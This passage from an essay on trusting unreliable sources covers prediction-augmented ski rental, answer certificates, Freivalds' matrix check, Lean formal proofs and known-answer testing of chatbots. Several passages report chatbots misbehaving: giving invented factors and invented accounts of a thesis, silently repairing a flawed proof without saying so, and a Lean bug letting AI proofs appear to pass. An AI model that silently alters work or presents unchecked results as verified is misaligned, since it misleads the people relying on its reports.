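| Fewer than 10 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 100 | 29 |

The compromise costs 4 more than complete trust when a prediction of a long season is right, but the skier never pays more than 29. It does not help with every mistake. For example, in the second row, the skier rents for four days, buys on the fifth and never skis again, which costs more than buying at the start.

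Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how much even a cleverer rule can gain from good predictions without risking more on bad ones. If a fixed rule keeps the ratio to 1.4 when the advice is right, then in a 15-day season with correct advice the skier can spend at most 14, and so must buy by day 5. Suppose another skier gets the same advice, but the season ends on the day of the purchase. If that is day 5, the skier has spent 14 when 5 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.8, and an earlier purchase makes the ratio even higher. So any such rule must risk a ratio of at least 2.8 when the advice is wrong. More detailed advice can't improve on this limit, and a single bit stating whether the season will last ten days is enough to reach it.

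A skier can get slightly better guarantees by choosing the day to buy skis partly at random. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, a random version of their rule with λ = 0.6 keeps the average cost to at most 1.33 times the lowest possible when the prediction is right and 2.8 times when it is wrong.

The rule that reaches the limit differs from the one in the table after a short prediction, when the skier buys on day 10 instead of day 20. This lowers the worst ratio from 2.9 to 2.8, but it can be expensive when the prediction is nearly right. If the prediction is nine days and the season lasts 12, the skier pays 19 under this rule and 12 under the other. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a method with the best possible pair of guarantees may still do badly when the prediction is only slightly wrong. An asker whose source tends to be close but not exact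 should care more about how a method performs with small errors than at either extreme.

The asker still has to choose λ. In *Algorithms with Predictions*, Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) suggest a low value for someone very confident in the predictions and a higher one for someone averse to risk. At λ = 0.1 the limits are 1.1 and 11, and at λ = 1 the skier ignores the prediction. Choosing λ therefore requires judging the source, but these methods limit the damage if the asker judges it wrongly.

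If the source states how confident it is, the asker can use that too. In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025), the skier follows the cautious rule unless the stated probability of a long season is high enough. The guarantee depends on a limit on how badly calibrated the source is, which the skier would have to work out from the source's past record.

Two papers from 2026 deal with sources that give a probability for every possible length of season. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, show why this can be better than a single number. Suppose skis cost 3 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and there is an 80% chance of one day's skiing and a 20% chance of five. A skier who knew only the average, 1.8 days, would rent throughout and pay 1.8 on average. A skier who knew both chances could rent on the first day and buy if there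 was a second, paying 1.6 on average. Kim and Fan limit how far the skier follows the advice, in case it is misleading. With skis at 10 and λ = 0.5, the skier never buys before day 5 or after day 20, and the ratio stays at or below 2.9 however bad the advice.

Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, handle small forecast errors by adding a delay. The skier works out the best day to buy if the forecast is right, then waits another √b days, where b is the price of the skis. If the skis cost 100, the delay is ten days. Suppose the forecast is that most seasons end on day 20, so the best plan is to buy on day 21. If most seasons really end on day 21, a skier who follows the plan exactly will usually spend 100 on one day's skiing, while a skier who waits until day 31 will usually still be renting when the season ends.

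The method's extra cost over the best plan grows only as √b when the forecast is accurate, and no faster than b log b however bad the forecast is. Cui and Dinitz prove that any method that does as well with accurate forecasts must risk an extra cost at least on the order of b log b with bad ones.

Other askers get a long series of hints, some good and some bad. Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026), in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, assume that each hint has the same independent chance of being bad, and that a bad hint may be as harmful as an enemy could make it. In their method, for each decision, the asker follows the hint blindly with some fixed probability and otherwise does what they would have done without hints.

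If a charity must give each volunteer a job on arrival and cannot change it later, the best method without hints fills on average at least 63% as many jobs as a perfect arrangement would. If the charity follows half the hints, the guarantee rises to 79% when all the hints are good, but it is 71% when a fifth are bad and 50% when all are bad. On these guarantees, the hints are worth using as long as fewer than about 39% are bad.

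The charity doesn't have to know that percentage for the guarantees to hold, though knowing it would help in deciding how many hints to follow. The guarantees also hold over any stretch of the work, even if the hints get worse halfway through. Dallot and colleagues recommend their approach for long series of decisions, not for single ones such as ski rental. A skier gets only one prediction, and needs to know how far off it might be as well as how often such predictions are wrong.

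## Checking the answer instead of trusting the source

The calculations so far depend on knowing something about the source, such as how often it is right or how many lies it may tell. An asker who can check the reply itself may not need to know anything about the source. This works best when checking a reply takes much less effort than finding one.

### A number and its factors

Suppose someone wants to know whether 9,999,960,800,038,127 is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it exactly. They could divide it by one prime after another, but they would have to try nearly all of the roughly 5.8 million primes below 100 million before finding one that divides it exactly. By hand, at one division a minute, this would take about 11 years without a break.

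If a source replies that the number is 99,999,787 × 99,999,821, checking takes a minute or two. The factors are 213 and 179 less than 100 million, so their product is 100 million squared, minus 392 times 100 million, plus 213 × 179, which matches the original number. This check is equally valid whether the reply came from a mathematician, a liar or a machine that prints random digits.

Loukides (2023), in *Getting the Right Answer from ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot whether this number was prime and how it had worked that out. ChatGPT correctly replied that the number was not prime, but wrongly claimed that it was divisible by 29. Dividing it by 29 leaves a remainder of 10. Asked to reconsider, ChatGPT apologised, wrote a correct program for testing the number and, without running it, gave the factors as 193, 518,401 and 3,215,031,751. An asker can reject those factors without a calculator,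 because their last digits are 3, 1 and 1, so their product ends in 3, while the number ends in 7.

Anyone who can multiply can check a proposed pair of factors without knowing how to find them. Loukides's conclusion that people who need to know an answer is correct must be able to solve the problem themselves, or do the research needed to solve it, is therefore too strict. But the asker does have to request an answer that can be checked, such as a list of a number's factors instead of a bare "not prime".

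Chatbots have improved a lot since that test. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at multiplying large numbers. He did not imagine that AI models would be finding mathematical proofs within five years.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Computer scientists call the evidence that lets someone check an answer a *certificate*. The class NP contains every yes-or-no question for which each "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 100 million?" belongs to NP, and the factor is the certificate. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without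 a certificate. Nobody knows whether P equals NP. If it does, every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT, which the Chinese science reporter 许 (2026) explains with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. But if a source offers a setting, the asker can check it just by reading down the list of rules. A quick method for solving 3-SAT would give a quick method for answering every question in NP.

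In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs, found by their AI models, that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that also counts the solutions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's method as roughly n log log n/√(log n), which, for large enough n, is smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that by late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof only 18 pages long.

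The new method has not closed the gap between finding a solution and checking one. Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that 3-SAT still has no known polynomial-time algorithm, so P may or may not equal NP. The method also gives no new result for some other famous problems in NP, such as planning a travelling salesman's route. It makes even less difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Someone with a few hundred switches will keep using the older programs, which often work well, and will still be glad of a source that hands over a solution.

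### Checking with random numbers

Sometimes an asker can check an answer quickly without any certificate. A *matrix* is a table of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two square matrices with n rows each takes about n³ multiplications, or a billion when n is 1,000. OpenAI has found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps for very large tables, a result listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In 1979 Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a product in only about n² steps, roughly as many as it takes to read the tables.

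Suppose a source replies that A times B is C. As Raskhodnikova (2022) explains in *Randomness in Computing*, a set of course slides, the asker never has to multiply A by B:

1. Toss a coin for each column to make a list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a new list, Br.
3. Multiply A by that list, which gives A(Br).
4. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
5. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ anywhere.

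To multiply a table by a list, the asker takes each row, multiplies its numbers by the matching numbers in the list, and adds up the results. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the source gives the last number as 51. The asker's coins can land in four ways.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
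| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | C passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | C passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject C |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject C |

Half the tosses expose the error here, and at least half do for tables of any size. If C has a wrong number in some row and column, turning over only that column's coin changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in that row by the size of the error. The gap cannot be zero both before and after, so at least one toss in each such pair exposes the error.

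A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes a single round with probability at most 1/2. With new coin flips each round, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The asker must toss the coins after the source has replied, or at least keep them secret, because a source that knew r could make up a wrong C that agreed with it. For the same reason, a check that uses the same list every time will always miss certain errors. Mascagni, Ji and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, point out that their random version has no errors that it always misses, which makes it useful for catching hardware faults. Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix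 Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, call it a longstanding challenge to find a check that uses less randomness and is still faster than multiplying the tables.

### Using a source to check itself

In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) developed a general theory of such checks. Their *program checker* tests a program's output for one particular input, and may run the same program on related inputs as part of the test. If the program is right on every input, the checker should pass it. If the output being tested is wrong, the checker should almost certainly report an error. If that output is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may pass it or report an error.

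Suppose a program decides whether two railway maps without station names show the same network drawn differently. If it returns "same", the checker can use the program to match up the stations one at a time, and then see whether the lines agree.

If the program answers "different", there is no matching to inspect. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the maps, redraws it with the stations in random places, and asks the program whether the new drawing matches the first map. If the two maps are different, a correct program will always get this right. If they are the same, the program can't tell which map the checker copied, so it has only a half chance of being right. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, a program that wrongly answered "different" has less than a one in a million chance of passing every round.

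The same trick works between people. A colour-blind man has two socks that look identical to him, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the friend is right 20 times in a row, the man can be confident that the socks differ, although he still cannot see the difference.

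Computer scientists call such a conversation an *interactive proof*. The person making the claim may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, while the person checking it has only modest computing power and a supply of random numbers. An honest claimant can convince the checker of a true claim, but nobody can convince the checker of a false one except by great luck. Interactive proofs exist for every question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. A single winning line of play would not prove this, because the opponent could have moved differently, but a long enough conversation could. However, the person making the claim may have to do an enormous amount of work.

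### Proofs that a computer has checked

Anyone competent should be able to check a mathematical proof, but many proofs are too long or too obscure. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous proofs and had to trust their authors and other readers. Journal referees can also miss errors. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argued that a published article claiming to prove P ≠ NP fell far short because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods.

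A *formal proof* leaves out no steps, so a computer can check each one against the rules of logic. Lean is the software mathematicians use most for this. Until recently, such proofs were hard to write. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. AI can now do most of the writing. In 2026 an Anthropic project produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. In November, Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Naru News, *What is a formal proof*).

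These proofs let people accept a theorem from a source they have no reason to trust. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and a colleague were using on a related problem, and OpenAI denied it. The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, and Scientific American, which covered the dispute, reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

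People also no longer have to understand a proof before they accept the result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that OpenAI's proof of one of Yuen's favourite open problems was correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need some time to digest it. According to 许, Impagliazzo, whose hypothesis OpenAI had refuted, told a reporter that the first version of the refutation was completely unreadable. Experts helped prepare a clearer version, because mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is.

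Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that believing a result because Lean has checked it is still basically an appeal to authority. That is true for anyone who neither studies the proof nor runs the software, but the authority is now a program that anyone can in principle run, rather than the company that made the claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its author ran out of memory trying to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on an ordinary machine, and had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

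Lean can also have faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let at least three supposed proofs by an AI system appear to succeed without passing the usual check.

### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean's own language, but a person still has to decide whether that is the statement they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No one could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and the mistake can go unnoticed.

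Such mistakes are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of problems used to test AI provers, along with their variants, and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm. Some statements had conditions that contradicted one another, so anything followed from them. Others left out part of the problem, such as a request to find when two quantities are equal. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level mathematics into Lean changed the meaning.

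The asker also has to check what a Lean file covers. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that come with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves more than this, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it proves the conjecture.

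Reading the statement is usually much quicker than reading the proof. Szeider read the statement for OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and confirmed that it was the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes the proofs. Some statements are hard to check, though. A formal theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions.

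A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect explanation. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and produced a valid proof. The researchers also found places where OpenAI's paper on Navier–Stokes states stronger intermediate results than its Lean code proves. They say only that Lean has not shown the paper's written argument to be right, not that the paper is wrong. This matters mainly to someone who plans to borrow a step from the paper rather than just use the theorem.

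### When checking pays

Suppose a source is right with probability p, and the asker has a check that never makes a mistake. The asker always pays for asking and checking, and if the reply fails, also has to do the work. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

cost of asking + cost of checking < p × cost of doing the work oneself.

If asking and checking take 10 minutes together and the work takes 60, p must be above 1/6. With a source that is right half the time, the asker spends 40 minutes on average, and with one that is right a tenth of the time, 64. A source can therefore be wrong on most occasions and still be useful. (Looking up a court case takes a few minutes, so the lawyers who trusted ChatGPT's citations can hardly blame the cost of checking.)

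An asker whose first reply fails may do better to ask again than to start work. If each new reply has the same independent chance p of being right, asking until one passes takes 10/p minutes on average. That is less than 60 minutes when p is above 1/6, as before, and 20 minutes when p is 1/2. But if the source keeps repeating its mistakes, no reply will ever pass.

Many checks make mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common reason was that it repaired a student's small error so that the Lean version would run, much as the chatbot did with the bad factorisation. Such a repair can hide the mistake the student needs to find.

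Suppose a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. How much the asker can trust an answer that passes still depends on how often the source is right. The table shows the results of checking 1,000 answers.

| Right answers from the source | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 20 | 2% |
| 500 | 475 | 100 | 17% |
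| 100 | 95 | 180 | 65% |

The check catches four in five wrong answers, but with the worst source, nearly two-thirds of the answers that pass are still wrong. A second check of the same quality would cut that share to 29% if it did not tend to miss the same errors. Running the first check again might not help. Repeating Freivalds' method does help, because each round makes new random choices and never rejects a right answer.

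Errors that the check misses also affect the time calculation. With the source that is right half the time, asking, checking and redoing the rejected answers takes 35.5 minutes on average. This is less than the 40 minutes with a perfect check only because the asker accepts some wrong answers. One answer in ten is wrong but passes the check, so the asker comes out ahead only if each such error takes less than about four hours to fix. With the source that is right a tenth of the time, the limit is 36 minutes.

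### Answers that resist checking

In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer questions only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person. For instance, it could say where the remains of the missing airliner MH370 are, and searchers could check without trusting it. Many useful questions do not have answers of this kind.

Omissions are hard to detect. Suppose someone planning a winter walk asks which gates on the route are locked, and the source names two. Phone calls confirm that both are locked, but they don't reveal whether a third gate is locked too. To be sure the list is complete, the walker would have to ask about every gate on the route, which is the job they wanted the source to do.

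Claims that something does not exist have the same difficulty. The definition of NP guarantees a certificate for "yes" but not for "no". A setting of the switches proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every unsolvable puzzle. Some claims of nonexistence in mathematics do have short certificates. For example, a prime number has no smaller factors except 1, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. A historian has no comparable way to prove that no letter from a minor poet survives.

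Aaronson points out that if the genie fails to produce evidence, that is valuable in itself, because it means there is none. But the asker can conclude this only if they trust the genie to find any evidence that exists. When an ordinary search engine or chatbot finds nothing, the asker has to judge how thorough the search was.

Some computations are hard to check too. In *Updates!*, Aaronson describes an experiment in which a quantum device used 3,050 photons to produce random samples. Its builders say that no ordinary computer could match it, but an ordinary computer would need exponential time to check the samples directly.

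An asker can check a forecast only by waiting, and by then it is often too late to act on it. One reader suggested asking Aaronson's genie for winning lottery numbers, and another asked what evidence could convince anyone before the draw that the numbers were right. If the forecast is a probability, even waiting may not settle it, because a dry day does not show that a 70% chance of rain was wrong.

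Advice is even harder to check, because the asker can easily mistake a plan that sounds good for one that will work. Commenting on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz gave the example of asking for a plan to solve climate change that people would expect to succeed, and suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan is bad. That is sensible, but people can misjudge such an argument as easily as they can misjudge the plan. Someone who asks whether to take a job in another city can check the salary, the rent and the train times, but not whether they would have been happier staying where they were. An adviser who explains the reasoning makes it easier to see which facts to check.

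## Testing the source on questions with known answers

Croesus, who ruled Lydia in the sixth century BC, needed advice he could not check. Persia was growing stronger, and he wanted to know whether to attack it. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, he began by testing the oracles. He sent messengers to seven of them, with orders to ask, on the hundredth day after setting out, what the king was doing. After they had left, he thought of something nobody could guess. When that day came, he cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid.

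The priestess at Delphi told the messengers that she could smell a tortoise boiling with lamb, with bronze beneath and bronze above. Croesus was also satisfied with the reply from the oracle of Amphiaraus, though Herodotus could find no record of what it said. Croesus sacrificed 3,000 animals to win Delphi's favour and asked both oracles whether to attack the Persians. Both replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, destroying his own empire.

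Croesus's test question was good in that the answer was hard to guess, and the messengers could not give it away because they did not know it. But he asked each oracle only one question, about what he was doing that day, which is very different from how a war will end. He also accepted a reply about the war that would come true whichever side lost.

### Replies that fit any outcome

When Croesus complained, the priestess answered that he should have asked whose empire the god meant. *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus*, a chapter of a commentary on Herodotus, notes in his defense that the oracles had also advised him to ally himself with the most powerful Greeks, which does make the prophecy seem to mean that Persia would fall. Even so, Croesus risked his kingdom on an implied meaning when he could have sent another messenger to ask.

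Asking again does not always help. Croesus also asked whether his reign would be long, and the priestess told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes. He assumed this would never happen. Herodotus relates that after Croesus was defeated, the oracle at Delphi explained that the mule was the Persian king Cyrus, who had a Median mother and a Persian father.

Anyone testing a source should decide before hearing the reply what would count as a wrong answer. If nothing would count as wrong, the source has not answered the question. Without that decision, a fortune-teller who tells every customer that they have recently had a disappointment will pass the test every time.

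### How many questions to ask

Even one test question can help. The source from earlier is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or 20% of the time, so its first reply has a 50% chance of being right. If it answers a known question correctly, the probability that it is the better kind rises from 50% to 80%, because the better kind is four times as likely to answer correctly. The chance that its next reply is right is then 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

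A wrong answer would have been just as helpful, because the chance that the next reply is right would have fallen to 32%, and the asker could reverse that reply and be right 68% of the time. After two correct answers the chance rises to 76%, and after three to 79%, which is almost as high as it can go.

Three questions are enough here only because the asker knows there are just two possibilities. Most sources could have any error rate, and a short test cannot rule out a fairly high one. A source that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4% chance of answering 30 questions without a mistake (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The table gives the highest error rate at which a perfect score would still have a 5% chance.

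| Questions, all answered correctly | Error rate the source could still have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Except in very short tests, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of questions. It is cautious, not the most likely error rate. Someone who first thought every error rate equally likely should, after 30 correct answers out of 30, put the chance that the next answer is wrong at about 3%.

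An asker who tests many sources and keeps the best one has to be more careful, because that source may just have been lucky. If each of Croesus's seven oracles had had a 5% chance of getting his question right, there would have been a 30% chance that at least one did. If 1,000 people toss coins to predict whether a share price will rise on each of ten days, on average about one of them will get all ten right. The asker can guard against this by testing the best source again on new questions.

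(A lucky guess at a tortoise stew is much less likely than 5%, so luck is a poor explanation of Delphi's success. A good storyteller is a better one.)

The choice of questions matters as well as the number, because an asker can't tell a good source from a bad one using a question that both answer equally well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four chatbots each answered the same questions in two languages. All eight runs were right on 209 questions, nearly half the total, and wrong on another 28, so only the remaining questions could help anyone choose between the four chatbots.

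### Whether the results carry over

A test shows how well a source did on the questions in it. To conclude anything about other questions, the asker has to assume that the source will do about as well on those.

Random sampling can justify this assumption. Suppose a library is considering a chatbot to answer enquiries. The librarians could pick 200 enquiries at random from last month's log, find the answers themselves and mark the chatbot's replies. If it gets 95% right, they can expect about the same next month, provided readers keep asking the same sorts of question.

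Examiners can ask only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, so they rely on people misunderstanding it in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out this assumption formally and calls a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A keystone is a sound test of a chatbot only if chatbots misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

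In one study, seven models, all from early 2025 or before, had to define 32 concepts, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was a genuine example, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, broke it when completing a poem, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme. These models are now old, and a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in people, since plenty of students can recite definitions that they cannot use.

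Magnus doubts that known-answer tests work on chatbots at all. (Magnus calls this kind of testing "calibration", which has nothing to do with stated confidence.) If an ordinary source is right about everything someone already knows, that person can reasonably trust it a little further, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ended exactly where their own did. But Magnus argues that a chatbot's reliability on one topic is little indication of its reliability on another.

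The example is again the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a name that appears in only a handful of papers. In 2023, when Magnus began by asking ChatGPT about the thesis, it replied that it had no information. When Magnus asked first about inductive risk, a much-discussed argument related to the thesis, the answer could be pretty good. But when Magnus then asked how the two were connected, ChatGPT produced several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. Someone who knew about inductive risk and used it to test the chatbot would therefore have trusted an invented account of the thesis.

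The test question did harm in this case, because without it ChatGPT would have replied that it knew nothing. An asker can avoid that by testing a chatbot in one conversation and asking the real question in another. Even then, a source that can explain a famous argument, whether a person or a chatbot, may not be able to explain an obscure one, so the test question should be about as obscure as the real one.

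Newer models' accuracy is still uneven, though often in ways an asker can anticipate. In the Iranian exams, all four chatbots scored between 80% and 87% in subjects with mostly written questions, such as databases and algorithm design. In electronics, where every question came with a figure, Grok 4 scored 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53%. An asker who had tested either model only on written questions would have badly overestimated its accuracy on circuit diagrams, but could easily have included a few diagrams in the test.

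Some gaps close as models improve. According to *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), the earliest models tested scored above 85% in classical and quantum mechanics, but ChatGPT-4o at first scored only 56% in electromagnetism. The later ChatGPT-o3 gave the most consistent results across the topics.

Other gaps are harder to foresee. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave quiz questions on 288 topics to 30 models, all much smaller than the leading ones. The models did well on history, geography and mathematics, but worse on celebrities, music and films. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly identified what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant. The models also did better in English than in Dutch, averaging 51% and 45% on the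 same set of questions.

Mosolova and Seddah also compared the models with people in a small pilot study. On a difficult topic, people did gradually worse as the questions got harder, while the models did about equally badly on easy and hard questions. A few easy questions on the right topic may therefore be enough to show that such a model does badly on it, but a correct answer to a very hard question on another topic would prove little.

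This evidence supports Magnus's warning about generalizing from one topic to another, but not the conclusion that testing is hopeless. An asker should therefore test a chatbot on the same topic, in the same language and with the same kind of material as the real questions.

### Questions the source has seen before

A source may also get a question right because it has seen the answer before, which doesn't show that it can answer other questions. A chatbot's training text may include published test questions with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes checking for this by rewording the questions, since a model that has memorised only the original wording should then do worse. On 100 questions from a widely used test, GPT-4o scored 59% with the original wording, 68% with a paraphrase and 59% with a more indirect version. These scores gave no sign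 that it depended on the familiar wording, though it could still have remembered the facts from seeing the questions.

Croesus avoided this problem by inventing his question and keeping the answer to himself. An asker can similarly use facts from their own work or family history, as long as the source could reasonably be expected to know them or work them out.

Test results also go out of date because, as Magnus points out, developers change chatbots between visits. When a chatbot stops giving a wrong answer that people have mocked, it may have improved generally, or its developers may have corrected only that answer, so famous trick questions make poor tests.

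### Track records

A source's track record, meaning the questions it has already answered for other people and the results, can save the asker the trouble of setting a test. Philosophers often treat track records as the best evidence of expertise, but Huang explains in *Track Records* that most people cannot obtain or judge them. Only a fraction of a scientist's beliefs are ever published, and someone who knows no chemistry cannot tell which of a chemist's past beliefs were right.

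Records can also mislead people who do understand them, because the best experts may take on the hardest questions. Suppose one surgeon succeeds in 95% of easy operations and 70% of hard ones, and another in 90% and 60%. If four-fifths of the first surgeon's operations are hard and four-fifths of the second's are easy, the first has an overall success rate of 75% and the second 84%, even though the first is better at both kinds of operation. Experts may also be keener to share controversial opinions than well-established ones, which would make the public part of their record unrepresentative.

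Huang mainly argues that records can do harm even if they are complete, correctly marked and open to everyone. In a computer simulation, scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads. Each round, they each toss the coin once, revise their opinion and predict the next toss, some more skilfully than others. Their records are their average *Brier scores*, calculated here as one minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result. For example, a forecast of a 30% chance of heads scores 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 0.91 if it lands tails.

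In one version of the simulation, the scientists rank one another by these records but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also move towards the average opinion of those with the best records. The second group ended up with less accurate opinions and was worse at recognising its real experts. Huang attributes this to the scientists settling too soon on the opinions of a few. After only a few tosses, a good record may be mostly luck, and once others copy the lucky scientists, it becomes harder to tell who is skilful.

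This warning applies mainly to experts who follow one another, because a patient who chooses a doctor by an old record does not change that record. But a patient who trusts the doctor other doctors admire most is relying on the process that went wrong in Huang's simulation.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A source that knows how the asker will mark the test can prepare for it. Suppose Alice tests whether a weather forecaster, Bob, is calibrated. Like forecaster A in the earlier example, he could pass by announcing the local average every day. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that he can pass without knowing the average, whatever the weather does, provided he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

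If his method uses no randomness, some possible pattern of weather will make it fail. For example, it could rain whenever he gives a chance of rain below 50% and stay dry whenever he gives 50% or more.

Bob can defend himself by keeping a tally of rainy days for each probability he forecasts. Suppose he has said 40% on 100 days and it rained on 50 of them, and he has said 50% on another 100 days and it rained on 40. Each morning he tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it rains, either the 50% tally gets closer to its forecast or the 40% tally gets further away, depending on the coin. If it stays dry, either the 40% tally gets closer or the 50% tally gets further away. Because the weather cannot depend on a coin he has not yet tossed, the two effects nearly cancel out on average. His total error therefore grows much more slowly than the number of days, and his forecasts become calibrated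 even though he knows nothing about the weather.

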